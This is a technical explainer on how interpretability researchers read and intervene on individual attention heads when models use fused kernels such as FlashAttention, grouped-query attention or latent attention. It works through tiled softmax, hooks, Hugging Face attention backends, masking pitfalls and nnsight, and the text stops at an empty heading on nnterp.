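# Access to individual attention heads under fused kernels, grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention

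## What an attention head computes and what researchers need to read or change

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies over a weighted mixture of the information those tokens hold. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, often want to see these weights for one particular head, or to switch the head off and see what the model then gets wrong.

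Reading and changing a head's intermediate values is easy on a small model running plain code, but often not on current models, because engineers have reworked attention to save time and memory. FlashAttention and similar programs compute attention without storing the table of attention weights. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention keeps one compressed vector per token, shared by all heads. Each of these removes something different, so the effect on a study depends on which intermediate value it uses.

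### From tokens to a head's output

A transformer carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while the feed-forward layers that alternate with them work on each token separately.

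Inside an attention layer, each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares queries with keys, and values are what it copies. In the notation of a single query $i$ and key $j$, the scheme that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* is:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

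The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle formula, called softmax, turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The table of weights $p_{ij}$, with one row per query and one column per key, is the attention pattern. The vector $z_i$ is the head output.

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps scores from growing too large. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into regions where gradients are almost zero. Language models must predict each token from earlier ones only, so before softmax the layer sets the score to $-\infty$ wherever $j$ comes after $i$, which makes the weight there exactly 0.

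Take one query and three keys, with scores of 1, 0 and 2. Real values are vectors, but single numbers keep the arithmetic visible.

| Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 10 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 20 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 30 | 19.96 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 24.21 |

The head output is 24.21. The natural logarithm of the third column's sum, ln 11.107 = 2.408, is this query's log-sum-exp (LSE). Since $p_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}$, someone who knows the LSE and can recompute a single score can get that score's exact weight without using the other scores. For the score of 2, $e^{2 - 2.408}$ recovers the weight 0.665.

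### One contribution per head

The layer then has to combine its heads. Vaswani and colleagues describe this as laying all the head outputs end to end and multiplying the long vector by one matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting $W_O$ into one block per head gives the same result in a more useful form:

$$\text{layer output}_i = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, z_i^{h}$$

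So the layer's output is a plain sum with one term per head, and "what head 7 wrote into the residual stream" has a definite meaning. One popular measurement follows directly. In direct logit attribution, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a researcher multiplies a head's term by the model's output vector for some candidate next word and reads off how far the head raised or lowered that word's score. This takes the head output and the model's weights, and nothing from the pattern. (It counts only the direct route to the prediction. Anything the head does by way of later layers is missing.)

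Researchers need to read or change a head's output before the output projection, while each head still has its own slice of the long vector. After the projection, every channel can contain a bit of every head. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, each layer has 12 heads of 64 numbers each and an output of 768 numbers, but zeroing 64 channels of that output doesn't remove a head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this mistake in an audit of existing code and compared it with the correct method, which zeroes the head's slice before the projection. Across all 144 heads of the model, the two methods' estimates of how much each head mattered on a copying task were essentially unrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. The mistake is easy to miss because the wrong method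 runs without errors and returns a plausible ranking.

### Reading a value and intervening on it

Researchers access these quantities through hooks. A hook is a point in the forward pass (one run of the model from input to prediction) where a user's code can read or replace a tensor (an array of numbers). Copying the tensor is a reading, and replacing it so that the rest of the model runs on the new one is an intervention.

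Researchers can read an attention pattern after the layer has finished by recomputing it from the queries and keys, if these are still available. An intervention, however, has to happen before the model uses whatever it changes. Editing the recomputed pattern doesn't affect the model's output, because the layer has already used the original.

It also matters which value the intervention changes. Suppose, in the example, a researcher wants to stop the query from drawing on key 3.

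- Setting its score to $-\infty$ before softmax makes the other two weights grow to 0.731 and 0.269. The head output becomes 12.69.
- Setting its weight to 0 after softmax leaves the others at 0.245 and 0.090. The row now sums to only 0.335 and the head output is 4.25.

Both can reasonably be called "blocking key 3", but they are different experiments. Removing the whole head is simpler than either because the code replaces $z$ and doesn't need the scores or weights.

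Researchers must also choose what to replace the head's output with. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. They argue that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant, and zeroing gave noisy results in their experiments. Ferrando and colleagues list other options, such as the head's output on one other input, or its output on an input with added noise.

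### Which studies need which quantity

Induction heads are the standard example of why researchers need to read attention patterns. These heads continue repeated sequences, so after "A B … A" they raise the probability of "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head must attend (give high weight) to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to. Only the attention pattern shows the first property.

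In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova needed all the kinds of access described so far. One of their models was Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. To find the induction heads, they fed in 50 random tokens repeated four times and averaged each head's attention weights on the tokens that induction would pick out. About 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. To remove heads, they replaced their outputs with averages recorded on other text. Then they restored the outputs and instead set to $-\infty$ only the attention scores that make up the induction pattern.

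In one task, the model judged whether four letters repeat in the form "A B A B" after seeing ten worked examples. The intact model got 91.3% right, where guessing gets 50%. Removing the top 1% of induction heads, about ten heads, cut accuracy to 59.7%, while removing as many random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. Blocking just the induction pattern in the same induction heads cut it to 65.3%. So most of the drop came from losing one specific set of attention weights, which researchers could not have shown from head outputs alone.

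The best-known circuit study needed much the same mixture. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" to a circuit of 26 heads. They found candidate heads by replacing a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names and following the effect along chosen paths through the model. They then used attention patterns to study what the candidates did. The heads that write the answer put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and the more weight they put on a name, the more strongly they wrote it (correlation above 0.81). Some of the paths ended at the queries of these heads, so the study also required changing one head's query while leaving its keys and values alone. This requirement is relevant to designs in which heads share keys and values.

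Some researchers also need attention patterns in bulk. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses attention patterns to separate a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, and a follow-up test that zeroes up to 800 of the heads the classifier relied on. Researchers who only want to know whether a head matters don't need its patterns.

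### The dispute over attention as explanation

Reading attention patterns is useful only if the weights explain something about the model's predictions, and *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) presents evidence against this. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither expectation held up well. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 is full agreement. For one negative review, they built a very different set of weights that gave the same prediction, 0.01.

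Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the weights are "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of alternative weights doesn't refute this. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that produced them and searched for alternatives separately for each example, which allows enormous freedom. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce misleading weights, the weights were less extreme and carried less information. A simple classifier for film reviews scored 0.905 when guided by the original model's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the misleading ones. On two news datasets, the original model did about as well with uniform weights as with learned ones, so those datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's predictions.

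The objection to the method seems right, but it isn't clear how much of the two papers' results carries over to a transformer with a thousand heads. Both mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, in which each word's vector already contains a good deal of information about its neighbours. A simpler reason for caution, which does carry over, is that attention weights don't reflect the size of the values they multiply, as Ferrando and colleagues note. If the third value in the example were 0.01 instead of 30, key 3 would still have a weight of 0.665 but would contribute almost nothing to the output.

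Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that, in practice, researchers treated attention patterns as a source of hypotheses, which they tested by intervening. Crosbie and Shutova's score edits had large effects, but a different edit did not improve performance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in every head of several small models. The weight on those tokens rose by 16–24%, but they saw no effect on two models, a mixed effect on a third and hints of harm on a fourth. However, they had confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results were at distances of 40 to 90. Because they applied the same bonus to every head, the result is a reason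 not to read much into averaged attention, but it provides little evidence about any one head.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the name only after a researcher knocks out the heads that normally copy it. A small effect from removing a head therefore doesn't prove that the head did nothing.

### Why the pattern is the expensive part

A GPU's main memory (also called global or high-bandwidth memory) holds tens or hundreds of gigabytes but is slow compared with the arithmetic units. Its on-chip memory sits next to those units and is fast but tiny. *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on attention code for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, reports that each GPU has 148 processors with 232 KB of shared on-chip memory each, or about 34 MB in all.

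The pattern has one entry for every query and key, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. For a layer with 32 heads, storing each weight in 2 bytes:

- at 4,096 tokens, 4,096² × 32 × 2 bytes = 1 GiB
- at 32,768 tokens, 32,768² × 32 × 2 bytes = 64 GiB

Those sizes are for one layer and one piece of text. Keeping the patterns of all 32 layers of a model shaped like Llama-3-8B would take 32 GiB at the shorter length and 2 TiB at the longer. Even the 1 GiB pattern is about thirty times too big for the chip's shared memory, so code that builds the whole pattern, such as eager attention (the plain step-by-step implementation), has to write it to main memory and read it back.

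A fused kernel is a single GPU program that does several steps at once and keeps the intermediate results on the chip, which avoids the round trip to main memory. *MpFA* (2026) describes how Blackwell hardware copies small tiles of queries, keys and values from main memory into shared memory, computes scores and weights on the chip, and writes only the final results back. According to *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), FlashAttention works in tiles so that the score and weight tables need not be stored in main memory. The weights exist only one tile at a time and are discarded before an ordinary hook runs.

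On long texts, head outputs take much less memory than attention patterns. With 128 numbers per head, all 32 head outputs for 4,096 tokens take 32 MiB, and this grows linearly with text length. Fused code has to write them out anyway, because they are the input to the output projection. Patterns are also small for short texts. At the 200 tokens of Crosbie and Shutova's induction test, a layer's patterns take about 2.6 MB. Patterns are harder to get for long documents, or from the fast code that people use in practice.

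### Three questions of faithfulness

Every way of recovering a lost quantity involves some change to the code or some recomputation, and either can mislead. "Faithfulness" has other uses in this literature (for Wang and colleagues it means that a circuit performs the task as well as the whole model does). As applied to tools for reaching a head's internals, it covers three separate questions:

- Does the instrumented model behave like the one in use?
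- Is the reported value the one the model used?
- Is an edited state one that the model could reach?

A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. Switching a model to eager attention gives accurate weights for that run, but the slower code adds numbers in a different order and rounds differently. Where two candidate next words are nearly tied, the run may produce a different word from the fast model, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Recomputing one head's pattern after a fused pass leaves the model's run unchanged, but any error in the recomputation makes the weights wrong. Suppose $d$ = 4 in the example and the code leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The scores double to 2, 0 and 4, and the weights come out as 0.117, 0.016 and 0.867, which still sum to 1 and look plausible.

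Whether the model could reach the altered state without intervention is harder to settle. Softmax can never produce a row of weights that sums to 0.335. Huang concedes that setting a head's output to zero creates a state the model never met in training, so part of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of what the head computes. Replacing the output with an average is a milder change, although an average of many outputs needn't resemble any one of them. Removing random heads as a comparison gives some idea of the size of the problem. In Crosbie and Shutova's letter task, this lowered performance by 5.4 points, while removing the induction heads lowered it by 31.6. An unreachable state can therefore still be informative if the study includes such a control.

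Everything so far applies to researchers who can run the model with their own code. An outside evaluator who can use a model only through a company's interface can't place a hook, and can't recover a given head's attention pattern from any amount of returned text or next-word probabilities. They can read and change only what the company exposes. Even if the company exposes attention weights, the evaluator has no queries and keys from which to recompute them, and so has to trust the company that the model used those weights.

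## FlashAttention: computing attention without storing the pattern

If a model uses FlashAttention, even researchers who can place their own hooks can't read the attention pattern, because the kernel doesn't store it. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) introduced this fused kernel, which computes the same head outputs as eager attention, up to rounding. Later versions changed much of the engineering but still don't store the pattern.

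A GPU program that fuses the steps of attention can still store the pattern. Dao and colleagues started from the code of Apex FMHA, an NVIDIA kernel that computed attention in one program but wrote the pattern to main memory for use in training. It handled at most 512 tokens. To handle longer texts, they had to stop storing the pattern, which required computing softmax without having a whole row of scores at once.

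### Softmax one tile at a time

Softmax divides each $e^{\text{score}}$ by the sum over the row, so no weight is final until the code has processed the last key. Standard code also uses the whole row to prevent overflow. A score of 100 would give $e^{100}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, which is too large for a 32-bit float, so the code first finds the row's largest score $m$ and then computes $e^{s-m}$ for each score $s$, which is never more than 1. The extra factor $e^{-m}$ cancels in the division because it multiplies both the numerator and the sum.

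Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) showed in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* that one pass over the row can produce both the maximum and the sum. They wanted to cut memory accesses from four per element to three. The code keeps a running maximum and a running sum. When a larger score appears, it multiplies the old sum by $e^{\text{old max} - \text{new max}}$ to put it on the new scale. FlashAttention applies the same correction to a running head output, so it can add in the values as it goes.

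The kernel loads a tile of queries and then works through the keys and values tile by tile. For one query, with $m$ starting at $-\infty$ and $\ell$ and $o$ at 0, each new tile of keys brings these updates:

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

After the last tile, the head output is $z = o/\ell$ and the LSE is $m + \ln \ell$. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) gave the algorithm this form.

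The earlier three-key example can be split into two tiles, the first with scores 1 and 0 and the second with score 2. The values are again 10, 20 and 30.

| Step | Running maximum | Old totals multiplied by | New unnormalised weights | Normaliser | Running output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 1 | 1 | – | 1 and 0.368 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| Tile 2 | 2 | 0.368 | 1 | 1.503 | 36.39 |
| Final division | | | | | 24.21 |

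In the second tile the maximum rises from 1 to 2, so the kernel multiplies both totals by $e^{-1}$ = 0.368. This reduces the normaliser to 0.503 and the output to 6.39. Key 3 then adds 1 to the normaliser and 30 to the output, bringing them to 1.503 and 36.39. Dividing the output by the normaliser gives 24.21, as before, and the LSE is 2 + ln 1.503 = 2.408.

This calculation never produces the true weights of the three keys, which are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The kernel computed 1 and 0.368 for the first two keys, discarded them before it reached key 3, and later corrected only their total. Key 3's weight doesn't appear because the kernel divides the output rather than the weights.

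(Anyone reimplementing this from Dao's paper should know that it prints the output's rescaling factor with a stray inverse. In the example, that would give a head output of 51.3, which can't be right for a weighted average of 10, 20 and 30.)

The 2022 version divided its running output by the normaliser after every tile. After the first tile, that output is 12.69, as in the earlier example where key 3 was blocked before softmax, because the kernel has so far computed attention without key 3. *FlashAttention-2* moved the division to the end because ordinary arithmetic on an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of 2020, is up to 16 times slower than matrix multiplication. It also swapped the loops. The original kernel took each tile of keys through all the queries, writing partial outputs back to main memory each time. The newer kernel finishes each tile of queries before writing its output.

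Real tiles are typically 64 or 128 tokens on a side. For a text of 4,096 tokens and tiles of 128, one head's pattern has 1,024 tiles. In a language model, queries cannot attend to later tokens, so the kernel skips the 496 tiles that pair queries only with later tokens. Dao reports that skipping tiles in this way makes attention 1.7–1.8 times faster.

### The intermediate numbers differ between versions

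If a researcher patches the kernel to write out its unnormalised weights, they are hard to interpret without knowing how that version scales them. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) rescales only when the maximum has risen enough for the correction to exceed a factor of 256. The rise in the example calls for a factor of only 2.7, so this kernel would normally keep the old maximum of 1. Key 3 would then get an unnormalised weight of 2.718 instead of 1, and the normaliser would end at 4.086 instead of 1.503. The head output and the LSE would be the same.

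*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that avoids rescaling altogether when there is no causal mask, by subtracting a fixed number (the shift) instead of the running maximum. With a causal mask, which language models use, the kernel takes the shift from the first block of keys and has a fallback for when that fails. It saves the inverse of the softmax denominator for the backward pass. If a kernel returns only that inverse, a researcher also needs the shift to turn a recomputed score into an attention weight.

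Dao and colleagues call their algorithm exact and prove that it returns the standard result, but this equality is algebraic, and the computed values may not match bit for bit. Zadouri and colleagues compute 10–25% of the exponentials in each row with a polynomial, because each processor on a B200 (a Blackwell GPU) can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. The polynomial's relative error is at most 0.009%, which is small compared with the change of up to 0.39% when the kernel then rounds the weights to BF16, a 16-bit format. Because of this rounding, someone who recomputes a weight of 0.665 in higher precision may get a number that differs by up to about 0.003 from the one the model multiplied by the value, even if the recomputed weight is more accurate.

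### What enters and leaves the kernel

The sizes below are for one layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each and a text of 4,096 tokens, at 2 bytes per number (4 for the LSE).

| Quantity | Size | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | 32 MiB each | Main memory, before the kernel runs |
| Scores | 1 GiB if stored | On the chip, one tile at a time |
| Unnormalised weights | 1 GiB if stored | On the chip, one tile at a time |
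| Final attention weights | 1 GiB if stored | Nowhere during the forward pass |
| Head outputs | 32 MiB | Main memory, after the kernel runs |
| LSE | 0.5 MiB | Main memory, after the kernel runs |

Methods that use only head outputs still work with FlashAttention. Researchers can read a head's output just before the output projection, replace it with an average to remove the head, or patch in the output from another text. They can also use direct logit attribution. However, they can't read an attention pattern or change an individual attention score or weight.

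Only some steps of the studies described earlier would have been possible with FlashAttention running. Crosbie and Shutova could have removed their induction heads, but they could not have found those heads by their attention weights or blocked just the induction pattern. Wang and colleagues could have changed one head's query, since queries are an input to the kernel, but they could not have measured how much weight the answer-writing heads put on the correct name.

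A researcher can make a few edits to the pattern by changing the kernel's inputs. If they set key 3's value to zero before the kernel runs, the head output in the example becomes 4.25, exactly as if they had zeroed key 3's weight after softmax. But this blocks key 3 for every query that attends to it, so it wouldn't work for Crosbie and Shutova, who needed to block particular pairs of query and key.

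### Why an ordinary hook can't reach inside

PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers run language models, builds a model out of modules. A module may be a whole layer or a single matrix multiplication. An ordinary hook attaches the user's code to a module, and PyTorch runs that code just before or after the module runs.

In eager attention, one line of Python produces the pattern as an ordinary tensor and a later line uses it. A module hook doesn't automatically capture the pattern, but a developer can have the module return it or add a hook point between the two lines. FlashAttention has no equivalent place in the Python code to add one. In Hugging Face's *fa2 compilable*, a wrapper around a modified FlashAttention-2, the whole forward computation is one call that takes the queries, keys and values and returns the head outputs, the LSE and some auxiliary tensors. Python code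 can run before or after that call but not during it.

Pausing the kernel partway wouldn't produce a pattern either. The GPU works on many heads and query tiles in parallel, each at a different stage, and for any one query the kernel discards the early weights before it computes the last ones. Retrieving them requires changing the kernel itself. Dao and colleagues list as a limitation that each new variant of attention needs its own low-level kernel, which takes considerable engineering and may not work on another type of GPU.

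Modifying the kernel has since become somewhat easier. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in a GPU language embedded in Python, and its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3. They report that other developers have already built variants of it. Most researchers will still find it simpler to switch to slower code, or to leave the kernel unchanged and recompute the attention weights they need from the queries, keys and LSE.

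Hooks still work for head outputs, because the output projection, which takes them as its input, is usually a module of its own.

### Gradients without a stored pattern

Gradients measure how much a final quantity, such as the model's error, would change if an intermediate value changed slightly. Training depends on them, and researchers also use them to estimate which heads matter without removing each one in turn. The usual formulas for attention's gradients require the pattern, so eager attention stores it during the forward pass and reads it back during the backward pass, which computes gradients from the last layer to the first.

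FlashAttention recomputes the pattern instead. In *FlashAttention-2*, the backward kernel reloads tiles of queries and keys, recomputes their scores and takes $e^{s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}$. This gives the final weights (0.245, 0.090 and 0.665 in the example), which the forward pass never produced. The kernel computes them on the chip one tile at a time and discards them after use.

Write $g_i$ for the gradient that arrives at head output $z_i$. Then:

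$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s_{ij}} = p_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j - g_i \cdot z_i)$$

Each softmax weight depends on every score in its row, so computing the score gradient would normally require a sum over the whole row. Dao and colleagues show that this sum equals $g_i \cdot z_i$, the dot product of two short vectors that are already available. In the example, with $g$ = 1, the score gradients are −3.48, −0.38 and 3.86. Raising key 3's score would raise the head output, and raising either of the other scores would lower it. The three gradients add up to zero because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

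The backward kernel returns gradients only for the queries, keys and values. It takes the gradient at the head output as an input, so that gradient is also available, and methods that multiply a head's output by its gradient work normally. The kernel computes the gradients for the scores and weights one tile at a time and discards them. But a researcher can recompute the weight gradient for any chosen pair from the output gradient $g_i$ and the value $v_j$, which are both accessible through hooks.

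Repeated runs may also give slightly different gradients, because several parts of the GPU add to the same query gradient in no fixed order and rounding depends on the order. FlashAttention-4 has a deterministic mode that fixes the order. Zadouri and colleagues report that this mode reaches up to 75% of the speed of one version of their normal backward pass, while the project's blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, gives 85–90%. For a study that ranks heads by small differences in gradient, the slower mode is probably worth using.

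### The option to return attention probabilities

The FlashAttention library's `return_attn_probs` setting returns the LSE and a tensor called `S_dmask` along with the head outputs, according to the third-party documentation in Context7's *flash attention*. The same documentation describes the setting as being for testing and cautions that the probabilities may not be scaled correctly.

Tiling could cause errors in the scaling. If a kernel wrote out its unnormalised weights as it produced them, the example would yield 1, 0.368 and 1, where the first two numbers are relative to a maximum of 1 and the third to a maximum of 2. Dividing each by their sum would give 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, which add up to 1 but still make keys 1 and 3 look equally important, when their true weights are 0.245 and 0.665. A researcher would have to compare this output with eager attention on the same queries and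 keys before relying on it.

The setting is more dependable for getting the LSE. Newer versions of FlashAttention-3 return only the head outputs unless the caller turns on `return_attn_probs`, as diffusers' *Fix Flash Attention 3 interface for new FA3 return format* explains. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models, had to change its code because it expected the LSE by default. Tools that recover attention weights from the LSE could break in the same way after an update.

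### What developers would lose by giving it up

The original measurements show why the kernel was widely adopted. Dao and colleagues timed the attention of GPT-2 medium on an A100, forward and backward passes together, for 64 texts of 1,024 tokens. Standard attention took 41.7 milliseconds and FlashAttention took 7.3. FlashAttention did more arithmetic because of the recomputation (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion), but it moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory instead of 40.3 GB. Training GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with FlashAttention and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's code, and the resulting models predicted text equally well.

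The memory saving was even larger. In a separate benchmark with 8 heads and 16 texts at a time, forward and backward passes at 4,096 tokens used 17,024 MB with standard attention and 836 MB with FlashAttention. On a 40 GB GPU, standard attention ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while FlashAttention still ran at 65,536.

These figures come from training, and a researcher who only wants to read a pattern loses less by giving up FlashAttention. In the same benchmark, the forward pass alone at 4,096 tokens took about twice as long with standard attention (16.5 milliseconds) as with FlashAttention (8.4 milliseconds). On short texts, code that stores the pattern can be about as fast as FlashAttention. Over a forward and backward pass, Apex FMHA, which stored the pattern, was about 4% faster than FlashAttention at 128 tokens and about 5% slower at 512.

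The advantage grew with *FlashAttention-2*, which Dao measured at 3 to 10 times the speed of standard PyTorch attention on an A100. It reached 230 trillion operations per second, 73% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Training a whole model of 2.7 billion parameters was 2.8 times as fast as without FlashAttention on texts of 8,000 tokens, but only about 1.4 times as fast on texts of 2,000 tokens.

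FlashAttention-3 then adapted the kernel to NVIDIA's H100, and FlashAttention-4 adapted it to the B200, where FlashAttention-3 doesn't run. Zadouri and colleagues report that FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200, 71% of the chip's maximum. They also report that it runs up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library, cuDNN 9.13, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in the GPU language Triton. Newer versions of cuDNN have adopted many of the same techniques and perform about as well.

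By September 2026, Stashuk and colleagues had a kernel with 7.3% higher throughput than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. It was 1.5% slower on the forward pass with a causal mask, the case that matters when someone runs a language model only to inspect its internals.

The 2026 comparisons are between fused kernels, so they don't measure how much slower eager attention is on a B200. Dao's factor of 3 to 10 is a better guide, but it's from an older GPU and mostly reflects training. The difference may hardly be noticeable for a single short prompt, but storing every pattern while training on long documents could exhaust the GPU's memory.

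## Hugging Face and nnterp: switching to the slower attention code

The simplest way to get attention patterns back is to run the model with eager attention instead of the fused kernel. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code, this means changing one setting. Eager attention is slower and uses more memory, and the researcher studies a run whose numbers differ slightly from those of a run with the fused kernel.

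### How Transformers picks the attention code

Each attention layer in Transformers computes its queries, keys and values, then passes them to an attention function that the library looks up by name. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists the names, which include `flash_attention_2`, `flash_attention_3` and `sdpa` (scaled dot product attention, PyTorch's built-in version). The plain version is called `eager`, and Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes it as matrix multiplication with no optimisation.

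Users choose an attention function with the `attn_implementation` setting when they load a model, and can switch later with `set_attn_implementation()` without reloading the weights. The default is SDPA. On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch picks whichever SDPA kernel should be fastest for the inputs.

This second choice means `sdpa` doesn't guarantee a fused kernel. The transformers commit *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA when key/value head_dim > 256* describes one failure. Some layers of Google's Gemma 4 have heads of 512 numbers, and PyTorch's usual fused kernels couldn't combine heads that long with shared keys and values. SDPA fell back to its unfused kernel without a warning, built the full table of scores and ran out of memory on long texts. Layers whose keys and values differ in length, as in multi-head latent attention, had the same problem on some systems. The fix gives every head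 its own copy of the shared keys and values, which a fused kernel can handle. The commit's test restricts SDPA to one kernel, so a fallback causes an error. Researchers who need to know which code ran can do the same with PyTorch's `sdpa_kernel`.

To get attention weights, a user passes `output_attentions=True`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* defines the result as one tensor per layer, holding every head's weights after softmax. But a layer can return only what its attention function returns, and the library's SDPA and FlashAttention functions return head outputs with an empty slot where the weights would go. They also log a warning to switch to `eager`, but only once per session, so it's easy to miss in a long-running notebook. The slot stays empty even if SDPA has fallen back to its unfused kernel, which computes the full table of weights.

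The same request works with `eager`. In a model that handles both images and text, the user can set `eager` for the text part alone and leave the image part on a faster function.

### A custom attention function can lose its mask

Transformers also lets users register their own attention function, which receives the queries, keys and values and returns the head outputs and, optionally, the weights. The function also receives the layer's module, so it could compute the attention pattern for one layer of interest and use SDPA for all the others.

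A custom attention function can end up running without a mask, the table that marks which tokens each query may attend to. Attention functions need masks in different formats, so the library keeps a second registry of functions that build them. If a user registers an attention function but no mask function under the same name, the library passes `None` as the mask. Hugging Face warns that this can silently remove the causal limit, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. It can also silently remove the limits that hide padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equal in length.

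The transformers commit *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* added this warning after its author lost causal masking this way while trying to change a minor detail of an existing model. Without this masking, the model "starts to cheat" because it can see the tokens it is supposed to predict.

In the running example, attention weights computed without a mask can look normal because they still sum to 1. Suppose the query belongs to the second token, so key 3 belongs to a later token. The correct weights are 0.731, 0.269 and 0. Without a mask they are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, so most of the weight is on a token that the model shouldn't see.

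Whether this happens depends on how the custom function handles `None`. The library's own SDPA function applies causal masking automatically when it gets a prompt without a mask, so a custom function that only passes its inputs to SDPA keeps causal masking but still loses padding masking. A function that computes softmax itself, as it must to return the weights, doesn't get this automatic causal masking.

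Users can also supply their own mask, which can cause a similar error. A numerical mask is added to the scores, so 0 keeps a token and $-\infty$ blocks it. If a researcher instead follows the familiar convention for padding masks, where 1 means keep and 0 means block, the scores in the example become 2, 1 and 2, and key 3 gets a weight of 0.422 instead of 0. SDPA also accepts true/false masks. Eager attention doesn't support them, and PyTorch adds them to the scores as 1s and 0s. Someone who wrote a true/false mask for SDPA and then switched to `eager` to see the weights could therefore make the same error without changing the mask.

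Two quick tests catch a missing causal mask. Every attention weight from a query to a later token should be exactly 0, and changing the last token of a text shouldn't change the model's predictions at earlier positions.

With a correct custom mask, a researcher can block a chosen query-key pair before softmax while still using SDPA instead of eager attention. However, the usual mask applies to every head, so it can't block the pair in only one head.

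### nnsight: running user code inside the original model

Most researchers would rather not write attention functions. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced nnsight, a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values. It wraps every PyTorch module in an existing model and exposes the module's inputs, outputs and gradients, while the model still runs its own code.

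The user writes ordinary Python inside a block that begins `with model.trace(...)`. In the 2024 design, nnsight converted this code into a graph of operations, which it could run locally or send to NDIF, a service that hosts models too large for most researchers' machines. Values existed only while the graph ran, so the user had to call `.save()` on anything they wanted to keep. According to the current project page for nnsight (version 0.8.4 in November 2026), the user's code runs interleaved with the forward pass. Code that reads the output of layer 6 waits until the model has computed that layer. If the code assigns a new value there, the model continues with that value. The code therefore has to access values in the order in which the model computes them.

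This is enough to remove a head under any attention function, fused or not, by overwriting the head's slice of the output projection's input. nnsight's `.source` feature gives access to intermediate steps in a module's forward code. It can reach the attention pattern in eager attention but not inside a fused kernel.

### What nnterp adds

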